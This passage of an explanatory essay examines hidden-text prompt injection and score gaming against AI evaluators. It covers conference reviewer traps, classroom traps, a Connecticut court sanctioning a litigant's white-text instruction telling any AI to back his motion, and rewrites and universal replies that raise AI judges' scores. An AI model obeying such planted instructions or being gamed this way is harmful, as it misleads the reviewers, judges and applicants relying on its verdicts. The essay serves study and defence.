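The other two measures have their own errors. The survey excluded everyone the conference had caught, and its volunteers included a higher share of top-rated reviewers than the full pool did. Correcting for this changed the rate only from 22.5% to 23.3%. Pangram's result is harder to use because detectors often misclassify a person's own text as AI-written after a chatbot has polished it. The true share of rule-breaking reviews is unknown but was almost certainly much higher than 1.5%.

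### What a flagged review doesn't prove

The two phrases are very strong evidence that a model read the marked PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review. They don't show how much of the review the model wrote or whether the reviewer also read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgment about the flagged reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews.

Reviewers' intentions probably varied. In the survey, those who admitted questionable uses of AI often mentioned heavy workloads, time pressure or uncertainty about the limits. Two months after the review period, 9.7% of the reviewers who answered the question weren't sure which policy had applied to them. This suggests that some violations were careless rather than dishonest, though a flag is still correct when the reviewer forgot the rule.

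The evidence is also weaker when a conference allows some AI help. The same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on those. The phrases could appear in a review because the reviewer asked the chatbot to write it, which the policy prohibited. They could also appear because the reviewer uploaded the paper to understand it, as the policy allowed, and then had the chatbot polish a draft in the same conversation.

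A randomized experiment gives some evidence on quality, though not on the flagged reviews themselves. Kim and colleagues randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy (1,686) to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the 15,191 that stayed, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the reviewing rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

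The ban made almost no difference to which papers were accepted. This doesn't show whether chatbot reviews are as good as human ones, because many reviewers ignored the ban, and many who were allowed to use a model used it only for small tasks. Papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were working under the ban. Pangram rated 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, so the ban seems to have changed behavior somewhat. The area chairs' ratings are also a weak measure, since people tend to rate longer reviews higher.

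ICML has since dropped the ban. In *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in December that the 2027 conference would apply the permissive policy to all papers. They say that rules about particular uses are difficult to enforce, and they recommend clearer guidance with examples of what reviewers may do. Under the new policy, a hidden phrase could still point to a review worth examining but could no longer prove a violation by itself.

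### NeurIPS and the argument about trust

NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 papers, after Nihar Shah shared the method with the organizers. Shah helped develop the method and led the work at ICML. NeurIPS prohibits reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because that breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. A hidden phrase suits this rule better than ICML's permissive policy because it can reveal that a reviewer uploaded the paper, which is itself a violation at NeurIPS.

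The trap caused trouble for honest authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew that objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

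The organizing committee wrote to reviewers who reported the text and told them not to penalize the papers. That didn't help authors whose reviewers noticed the text but didn't report it. A conference can reduce this risk by telling all reviewers that it may add hidden text and asking them to report any they find instead of lowering the score. It can also check the authors' original files for hidden text before adding its own. Otherwise, reviewers could mistake an author's hidden text for the conference's and not penalize it.

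Auer mainly objects that a trap "presumes bad faith" and so damages the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't fix the larger problems of peer review. Shah replies that the method is "viable and feasible" and that researchers expressed "overwhelming support" for it at ICML, because they were tired of colleagues pasting in chatbot reviews without any effort.

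Shah has an obvious interest in the method's success, and the survey responses were more mixed. Several respondents praised ICML's mechanism but called it "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models could get around it. Auer's objection also leaves out the trust that authors have to place in the conference. Almost three in ten ICML papers came from authors who had insisted on reviews without AI, and they couldn't check whether they got them. Announcing the check in advance would answer part of Auer's complaint. ICML's experience suggests that the check could still work, since the conference caught 506 people with a method that was already public.

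Secrecy causes another problem at NeurIPS. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organizers' copy of her own. One of the telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. If the organizers used the same phrases for every paper, the chance of a false match would depend on how often reviewers write those words, and the guarantee from the random draw would no longer hold. The committee declined to discuss details because that would make the method less effective. That is a good reason for secrecy during the review period, but anyone accused afterwards needs to know how the organizers chose the phrases and what the error rate was.

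### Traps in assignments

Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, used a much simpler trap in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution. He added white text telling a chatbot to mention Madagascar nonsensically. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of 35 students in two classes handed in answers with such a mention. One answer included the sentence "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon." All 32 failed that part of the exam. Gibson let them contest the grade, and two did.

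Gibson gave every student the same instruction, without choosing it at random or calculating the chance of an accidental match. He hardly needed the calculation, since a student is very unlikely to write such a sentence by accident. But one student who notices a shared instruction can warn all the others. The trap also doesn't show that the remaining three students wrote their own answers, since they may have read the chatbot's answer and deleted the nonsense. The figure of 32 out of 35 comes from two classes on one online task, so it is a poor estimate of how many students cheat in general.

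Arizona State University has a more elaborate system called IntegrityShield. It makes small changes to an assignment's phrasing, formatting or structure that keep the meaning the same for students but lead models toward recognizable errors. The university's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) reports that the system identifies AI-assisted work with "around 90% reliability" on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, with few enough false positives for classroom use.

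The missing false positive rate matters more than the 90%. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 use a chatbot to do the work and the system catches 18. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other 80, about 96% of the flagged students used a chatbot. If it wrongly flags 10%, only about 69% did. A coincidence is also more likely when the telltale sign is a wrong answer than when it is Madagascar, because students make mistakes too.

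Vivek Gupta, who leads the project, used IntegrityShield in his own course on language processing. The university reports fewer misconduct cases, better results in exams without devices and more visits to office hours. But Gupta introduced clear rules on AI at the same time, and the article mentions no comparison class, so the rules may explain much of the improvement. Students may also have cheated less because they knew about the system, in which case it helped the teacher even if it caught nobody.

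Hidden white text also fails in exams when a student photographs the page, because the chatbot receives only what is visible. Changes to the visible wording appear in the photo, so they may be more useful for printed tests.

### When the assistant mentions the trap

Newer assistants may tell the student about hidden text they find. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a test with two versions of an algebra quiz. Both showed the same five problems and an optional challenge. One also contained hidden text, including a sixth problem, a request for the model to identify itself, and a line from the film *The Shining*. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each received both versions with a request for a complete answer sheet.

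Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither identified itself, repeated the line from the film or carried out the other hidden orders. Unlike a demand for the model's name, an extra exercise looks like part of the user's task, so a teacher could expect a hidden exercise to work better on these assistants than a hidden order to write nonsense.

But both answer sheets pointed out that the sixth problem wasn't on the visible page. A student who read the sheet before copying it would learn about the trap and could leave that answer out. Older models were worse at exposing such traps. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether a paper contained hidden text of this kind, it found the instruction in at most 19% of cases. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so his result shows that current assistants can warn a user but doesn't show how often they do.

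### Screen readers and permitted help

Students who are blind or have low vision may use a screen reader, which reads a document's text aloud. Howard notes that assistive technologies rely on a PDF's stored text, so a student using a screen reader may hear the hidden instruction as part of the assignment.

The sixth algebra problem would be especially unfair because it sounds like any other question. A conscientious student who heard it would solve it and appear to have cheated. An instruction to mention Madagascar would sound strange, but a student might still follow it, since it seems to come from the teacher. Choosing the phrase at random doesn't protect this student, who was given the phrase and didn't produce it by chance. A reviewer with a screen reader is less likely to add two odd phrases to a review, but could easily blame the authors, as Auer did.

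A teacher can mark hidden text in a web page or PDF so that screen readers skip it. Programs treat such markings differently, so the teacher should test the file with the software the students use. Giving students who use screen readers a copy without the hidden text is safer, though it identifies them as needing one, and the copy can circulate. If a teacher can't do either reliably, the hidden text shouldn't be in the assignment.

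Permitted AI help causes a similar problem. A student who pastes the question into a translation tool may get the hidden instruction back as ordinary visible text, with no sign that the teacher had hidden it. Another student may be allowed to ask a chatbot for an outline and then write the essay alone, but the outline could contain the planted reference. If the rules allow such help, the phrase shows only that a machine processed the question, which the teacher had permitted. Before penalizing a student, the teacher would need to ask how the phrase got into the answer and look at the student's notes or drafts.

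## Deciding how far to rely on a system that people try to game

Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications and uses software to choose a shortlist of 20. Ten applicants hide text in their résumés, about the same share as in hireEZ's files, and eight of them reach the shortlist. If the software makes no other mistakes, it has wrongly chosen eight people and wrongly rejected the eight they displaced, so 984 of its 1,000 decisions are right. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98.4% accuracy, even though 1% of the applicants took 40% of the places.

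The damage depends on how selective the system is:

share of places lost = (share who manipulate × share of those who succeed) / share selected.

In this example, the share is (0.01 × 0.8) / 0.02 = 0.4, so eight people hold 40% of the 20 places. If there were 200 places, the same eight people would hold only 4% of them. Average accuracy hides the problem because most of the decisions are easy rejections. Software that rejected everyone would be right 98% of the time. For an employer who picks a few people from a large pool, a more useful measure is the share of those picked who deserve their place.

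### When gaming is worth the cost

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave this problem a standard form in *Strategic Classification* (2016), which models it as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule, and then each person who knows the rule changes their input if a better label is worth the effort or money the change requires. Developers usually train a classifier without accounting for the second move. Hardt and colleagues look for the rule that works best after people have responded to it.

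Suppose candidates need a score of 70 to pass, each would spend up to 10 units of effort to pass, and each extra point takes 1 unit to fake. Anyone within 10 points of the passing score would be willing to fake the difference. The operator can respond by raising the passing score to 80.

| True score | Pass mark 70 | Pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Fails, since 15 points cost too much | Fails |
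| 65 | Pays 5 and passes | Fails, since 15 points cost too much |
| 75 | Passes without paying | Pays 5 and passes |
| 85 | Passes without paying | Passes without paying |

The higher mark restores the selection the operator wanted, because only people with a true score of at least 70 now find it worthwhile to reach 80. But qualified candidates between 70 and 80 have to game the test for points they shouldn't need, and any who refuse fail. If true scores are evenly spread between 60 and 80, candidates put as much into gaming in total as before, but the qualified now do it instead of the unqualified.

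The correction also assumes that faking a point takes everyone the same effort. Someone who needs only half as much can get from 62 to 80 with 9 units of effort and pass, while an honest candidate with a true score of 75 fails.

Hidden text fits this model badly because gaining more points takes little extra effort. An applicant can type forty skills in white almost as quickly as four, so a higher pass mark would mostly exclude honest people. Apart from conscience, the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught.

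### How much detection it takes

Suppose gaming costs nothing, success is still worth 10, and anyone who gets caught loses the benefit and pays a penalty of 40. If q is the chance of getting caught, the expected gain is

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 40 = 10 − 50q,

which falls below zero once q exceeds 20%. For a benefit B and a penalty P, the threshold is B / (B + P). A penalty of 90 would lower it to 10%.

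Rejecting manipulated résumés protects the shortlist. But if rejection is the only penalty, an applicant who would have failed anyway loses nothing by trying, so only a 100% detection rate would deter them.

Making the model harder to manipulate also lowers the chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating. If hidden text works only 30% of the time, its expected benefit is 3 instead of 10, and a 7% chance of getting caught is enough (3/43). An employer may therefore deter more cheating by removing undisplayed text before scoring than by searching harder for culprits.

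False accusations make manipulation harder to deter because honest people also risk the penalty. If the check flags and penalizes a share f of honest people, the share of manipulators it must catch to deter them rises to 20% + 0.8f. With a false positive rate of 10%, it must catch 28%.

The greater harm is to people wrongly accused. A check that wrongly flags 1% of the 990 honest applicants penalizes about ten of them, at a loss of 40 each, or about 400 in total. The eight stolen places were worth only 80. Penalties are therefore justified here only if a person examines each flag first. If that review clears 95% of the innocent, the expected loss to honest applicants falls to about 20.

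These calculations show what to compare, but nobody has measured how well penalties deter hidden text. Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, and a secret check doesn't change that. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, finds good evidence that AI policies have spread but little evidence that they change behavior. For instance, AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy.

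### Hidden instructions in court

On August 6, 2026, the Connecticut Superior Court issued what appears to be the first US decision to punish hidden instructions aimed at a court, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a suit against New York Bariatric Group, had filed a motion in July that contained instructions in three-point white type for any AI model that read it to agree with the motion and work toward reversing a clerk's refusal of an earlier request.

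Judge Walter Spader found Elliott's hidden prompts without any software, by noticing unusual white space while reading the docket on paper. He then ordered Elliott to explain why the court shouldn't sanction him, which gave Elliott notice and a hearing. Elliott's next filing contained more white text, this time nonsense. On the morning of the hearing he filed a hidden greeting and video link, as Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) recounts.

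Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some of his motions had come back with only the word "denied". He called the later messages a joke. The judge did not believe him. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the order at length. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text hadn't affected any ruling, but Spader treated the attempt itself as misconduct. He compared it to an ex parte communication, a private message to the judge that the other side can't see or answer.

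No rule mentioned hidden text. Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to verify what an AI tool produces, but Elliott had tampered with what such a tool would read. Spader instead relied on older duties of candor and good faith, and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and made him file on paper, which he called in the order "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

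The sanction suits the offense, since white text doesn't survive printing. It also does limited harm if a court gets the facts wrong, because the litigant can still pursue the case. But it is a weak deterrent, because a litigant with a hopeless motion would risk little more than trips to the courthouse.

Elliott repeated his defense to Koebler (2026) in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. He argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever discover the text, or an AI encountered it and the audit had succeeded. But the second possibility includes the harmful case, in which a system follows the instruction and nobody notices. And like the authors who called their hidden requests for praise a trap for lazy reviewers, he had asked for the result he wanted, which a real audit wouldn't need to do.

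Brazilian courts have been harsher, and at least one of them had an AI system that a hidden prompt could reach. In May 2026, a labor court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* puts the value of the case at R$842,500.87, so the fine would be about R$84,250. In Bahia, the regional labor court's AI tool, Galileu, detected a hidden prompt, and the court fined the lawyer, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). A technical note for judges in Minas Gerais, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), classifies hidden prompts as a form of bad-faith litigation.

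A lawyer has more to lose than someone like Elliott, because a disciplinary referral can threaten a career. Other institutions need different penalties. The US Patent and Trademark Office charges $400 for filing on paper, so Bush and Gray doubt that it could copy the Connecticut remedy. They think the real deterrent for patent applicants is that a court could later hold the patent unenforceable.

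### Rejecting every paper by the same authors

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids authors from attempting prompt injection. The conference may reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors did not know. It also keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, explain that the penalty can apply to every paper that shares an author with the offending one, and they urge group leaders to be careful about which papers carry their names.

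The formula for deterrence shows why a conference would want such a rule. Suppose ICML accepts 27% of papers and hidden text would guarantee acceptance, which overstates how well the trick works. An author with one paper would raise the chance of acceptance from 27% to 100% by cheating if there were no risk of getting caught, so cheating is worthwhile until that risk reaches 73%. An author with ten papers expects 2.7 acceptances and could raise that to 3.43 by cheating on one paper, but would lose all of them if caught, so cheating stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 0.73/3.43, or about 21%.

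The rule is therefore hardest on senior researchers with many papers, who are probably not the people most tempted to hide text. The rule gives them a reason to check the files, which takes a minute per paper. But it also punishes people who had no say. A student could lose their only paper because it shares one author with the offending paper, even if the student never saw the hidden text.

Rejecting the manipulated paper is easy to defend, because the conference can't trust any AI-assisted review of it. Extending the penalty to people who neither wrote the hidden text nor had a chance to find it is much harder to justify, because it can't deter them from something they didn't know about. The rules use the word "may", so the program chairs can make this distinction but don't have to.

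### Notice, evidence and appeal

Operators should tell submitters before the deadline what is forbidden, that they check for it, and what the penalty is. This notice is fair to submitters, and deterrence depends on it. It should cover borderline cases, such as a template that adds hidden text or an author who wants to mark a file against AI reviewers. An operator that discovers a new trick can still act, as Spader did under general duties of honesty, but has more reason to start with a mild sanction.

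The accused person should be able to examine the evidence. For hidden text, the operator should keep the original file and show the displayed page next to the extracted text. Some hidden text is legitimate, as Bush and Gray note, so its content matters as much as its presence. Hidden skills may be left over from a résumé template, but a hidden instruction to a reviewing model is hard to explain innocently.

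A score from an AI-text detector doesn't meet this standard. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. With its default setting, a detector gave 28.2% of them (about 273) the maximum AI score. When the organizers analyzed the same papers in 100-word windows, the high-confidence share was 12.7% (about 123). For some 150 papers, then, an accusation would have depended on the detector's setting. The paper also cites research in which detectors were more likely to misjudge people writing in a second language.

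An accused person needs time to answer before the penalty takes effect, and someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. ICLR combines automated screening with checks by several people and an appeal, and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, sends integrity flags to senior staff. ICML's ethics page names who investigates but describes no appeal. An appeal matters more there than at most venues, because a shared list of offenders can affect a person long after the conference ends. If the appeal succeeds, the conference should tell everyone who received the list.

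These safeguards take time, so heavier penalties should require more of them. A recruiter who removes hidden text and scores the résumé again doesn't need to hold a hearing, because an innocent applicant loses nothing.

### Gaming in plain sight

None of these penalties applies to an author who raises an AI reviewer's score through ordinary, visible writing. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, call the simplest version paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper's source file and an AI review of it, asked once for a rewrite, and did not check the result. The average rise of 0.45 points in AI scores came from this experiment. Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain to style, but *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* points out that their method did not prevent the model from changing the scientific content.

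*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* closed this gap by dividing each paper into zones. The attacking system could rewrite the introduction and discussion and rephrase the methods without changing the facts, but it could not alter data, figures, equations or proofs. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds, guided by the AI reviewer's comments, and kept the best version. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

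Some of that gain may be luck, because the system kept whichever version scored best. Still, repositioning a paper against earlier work helped far more than polishing sentences. Emphasizing strengths reliably worked, but trying to explain away weaknesses often backfired.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested which changes affect AI reviewers' scores. Two models rewrote 120 ICLR papers in opposite directions on six features, and five AI reviewers scored the rewrites. The table shows the average change in the overall score.

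| Feature of the writing | Bolder or more elaborate version | More cautious or plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 |

An author who describes a paper's novelty cautiously loses almost twice as much as a bolder author gains. Like the raised pass mark, this puts honest people at a disadvantage, because scientists are supposed to be cautious about their own claims.

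The averages are smaller than in the repackaging attack, and the individual results vary widely. Emphasizing evidence raised scores by 0.93 points with one combination of models, while some reviewers lowered their scores. Applying all six bold changes at once helped when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but had almost no effect when GPT-5.5 did. After any rewrite, papers with low first scores also tended to score higher and papers with high first scores tended to score lower, as would happen if the first scores were partly luck. An author can't count on a particular gain, but one who can query the reviewer repeatedly can keep the changes that raise the score.

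Stricter instructions made the reviewer harsher but no better at telling good science from confident writing. They lowered the average score by 1.36 points, but the bold rewrites still gained 0.18 points, compared with 0.14 under the standard instructions.

Work on model judges had already shown that a high score can have little to do with an answer's content. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares two answers. The reply ignored the questions but had a win rate of 86.5%. It was designed to interfere with the judge's instructions, so it was closer to prompt injection than to persuasive writing. A year later, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that judges sometimes accepted a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer.

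*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that papers written by AI agents with no real experiments behind them have received favorable AI reviews. It also describes a 2026 test by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the change broke a link that the paper's conclusions depended on. In the other 540, the change was harmless. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

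That result is more worrying than a gain of half a point. A reviewer that slightly overrates good writing could still be useful if it marked down flawed science. But if it rewards presentation and misses the flaws, authors have a reason to spend their time on presentation.

The best remedy is to ask for evidence that is hard to fake. In one experiment that the survey cites, giving auditors a project's code, logs and records of its runs raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. Employers can ask for a work sample or a certificate. In the pass-mark example, this makes each point harder to gain for people who lack the skill and adds little work for those who have it. Keeping the reviewing model secret helps less, because changes that raise one model's score often raise the scores other models give.

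### What each arrangement catches and costs

An operator has options between trusting the software completely and switching it off. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 applications and a shortlist of 20. It assumes that a person spends five minutes on each file and sees the extracted text beside the page.

| Arrangement | Human time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | None | Nothing that has fooled the AI | All eight manipulators on the shortlist |
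| A person reads the 20 selected files | 1 hour 40 minutes | All eight | Good candidates the AI rejected |
| A person reads the 20 files nearest the cutoff | 1 hour 40 minutes | Close calls in both directions | Manipulators at the top of the list |
| A person reads 50 random rejected files | 4 hours 10 minutes | A pattern of wrongful rejections | Most individual errors |
| Several automated checks, with a person reading the flagged files | Depends on the number of flags | Tricks that at least one check can see | Tricks that fool all of them |
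| AI advises, and a person reads everything and decides | Up to 83 hours | Most errors the reader can recognize | Errors the reader accepts from the AI |

Reading the selected applications is the best use of the employer's time, because a manipulator gains nothing without being selected. It also makes deterrence less work. To give every manipulator a 20% chance of getting caught by random inspection, the employer would have to read 200 of the 1,000 applications. Reading 4 of the 20 selected applications gives the manipulators who were selected the same chance of getting caught, and takes 20 minutes instead of almost 17 hours.

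Human review near the threshold is popular because a system is least certain there when nobody is gaming it. Whether this review catches manipulation depends on the trick. The trained attack on AI reviewers usually produced the lowest accepting score, so an editor who reads borderline papers would see those cases. But one added sentence of praise lifted most job candidates on DeepSeek to first or second place, far from any cutoff, so a recruiter who checks only borderline candidates would miss them.

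Checking a random sample of rejected files can reveal the AI's mistakes about people who did nothing unusual. It works better for estimating how often the AI wrongly rejects people than for finding every person it wrongly rejects. If a sample of 50 contains no wrongly rejected candidate, the true rate among the rejected could still be about 6%. An employer who samples every month would get a much better estimate within a year, and would notice if an update to the AI changed the rate.

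Using several checks helps only if they miss different files. Two checks that each miss 20% of manipulated files would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% if both missed the same files. A second AI reviewer is not very independent of the first. In a simulation by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

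*AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer, is a more direct test. Its revisions to 30 papers raised that reviewer's score by 1.16 points and raised the score from a separate AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, by 0.65. Up to 44% of the gain may therefore have been specific to the first reviewer. The rest could be real improvement or a weakness that both reviewers share, and a third AI reviewer wouldn't settle which.

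Combining different kinds of checks works better. Comparing the visible page with the stored text finds hidden text, checking a certificate tests a claim, and a person can judge whether the whole document makes sense. Each check also adds false alarms. Two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of honest people can together flag almost 2%, so someone has to read the flagged files.

Using AI only as an adviser takes the most time, and the AI still has some influence. The survey cites an estimate that receiving an AI-assisted review raised a paper's chance of acceptance at ICLR 2024 by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 for borderline papers. It also describes a randomized study in which 103 teams checked whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams that let the AI lead about 37%. Newer models would probably narrow the gap, but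 the study is a reason not to assume that a person who nominally oversees an AI will correct its mistakes.

### Keeping the evaluator or withdrawing it

Human reviewers are far from perfect. In 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers, and they disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review. Tired recruiters and teachers are unlikely to be more consistent than trained scientists with written guidelines.

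AI reviewers also find things that people miss. AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied AI reviews alongside human ones for 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality, including finding technical errors, but thought they contained more technical errors themselves and overemphasized minor points. In a study of 82 papers from *Nature* journals that the survey cites, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism (60.0% to 48.2%), although its individual criticisms were less often correct.

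Those studies assessed the written criticism of papers that nobody had optimized for the reviewer. They support using AI to find problems for a person to check, which is a different task from deciding which papers to accept.

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews at all, partly because human scores predict acceptance better. Across 8,015 papers, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who decide on acceptance read the reviews and may trust the human ones more, and because their decisions can be wrong.

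Their other two reasons are stronger together. AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, and authors can raise AI scores by rewriting. If three people review a paper, an author who wants to game them has to guess three sets of preferences and can't test the guesses. If one model reviews every paper, an author can repeatedly test revisions on it or a similar model, and a trick that works for one author will work for thousands of others. Human inconsistency is unfair, but authors can't plan around it because it is largely random.

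A journal can keep using an AI reviewer if an editor checks its criticisms and its score carries no weight, since authors then gain little by gaming the model. It should stop using the score to screen papers if legitimate-looking rewrites often change the verdict, or if the model can't distinguish a sound paper from one with a broken argument. The journal can run both tests using papers it already has.

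Screening without software should be judged by the same standard. A recruiter who turns off the software is unlikely to spend 83 hours reading 1,000 applications. If she reads only the first 100 that arrive, the other 900 applicants get no consideration, and people will learn to apply early. Software that ranks the applications, with a person reading the shortlist and a sample of the rest, can easily be fairer than that.

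A university loses less by switching off its AI-text detector than a recruiter does by switching off its software, because the university's teachers read the essays anyway. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023, six months after releasing it, because of low accuracy. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's detector a month later. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.
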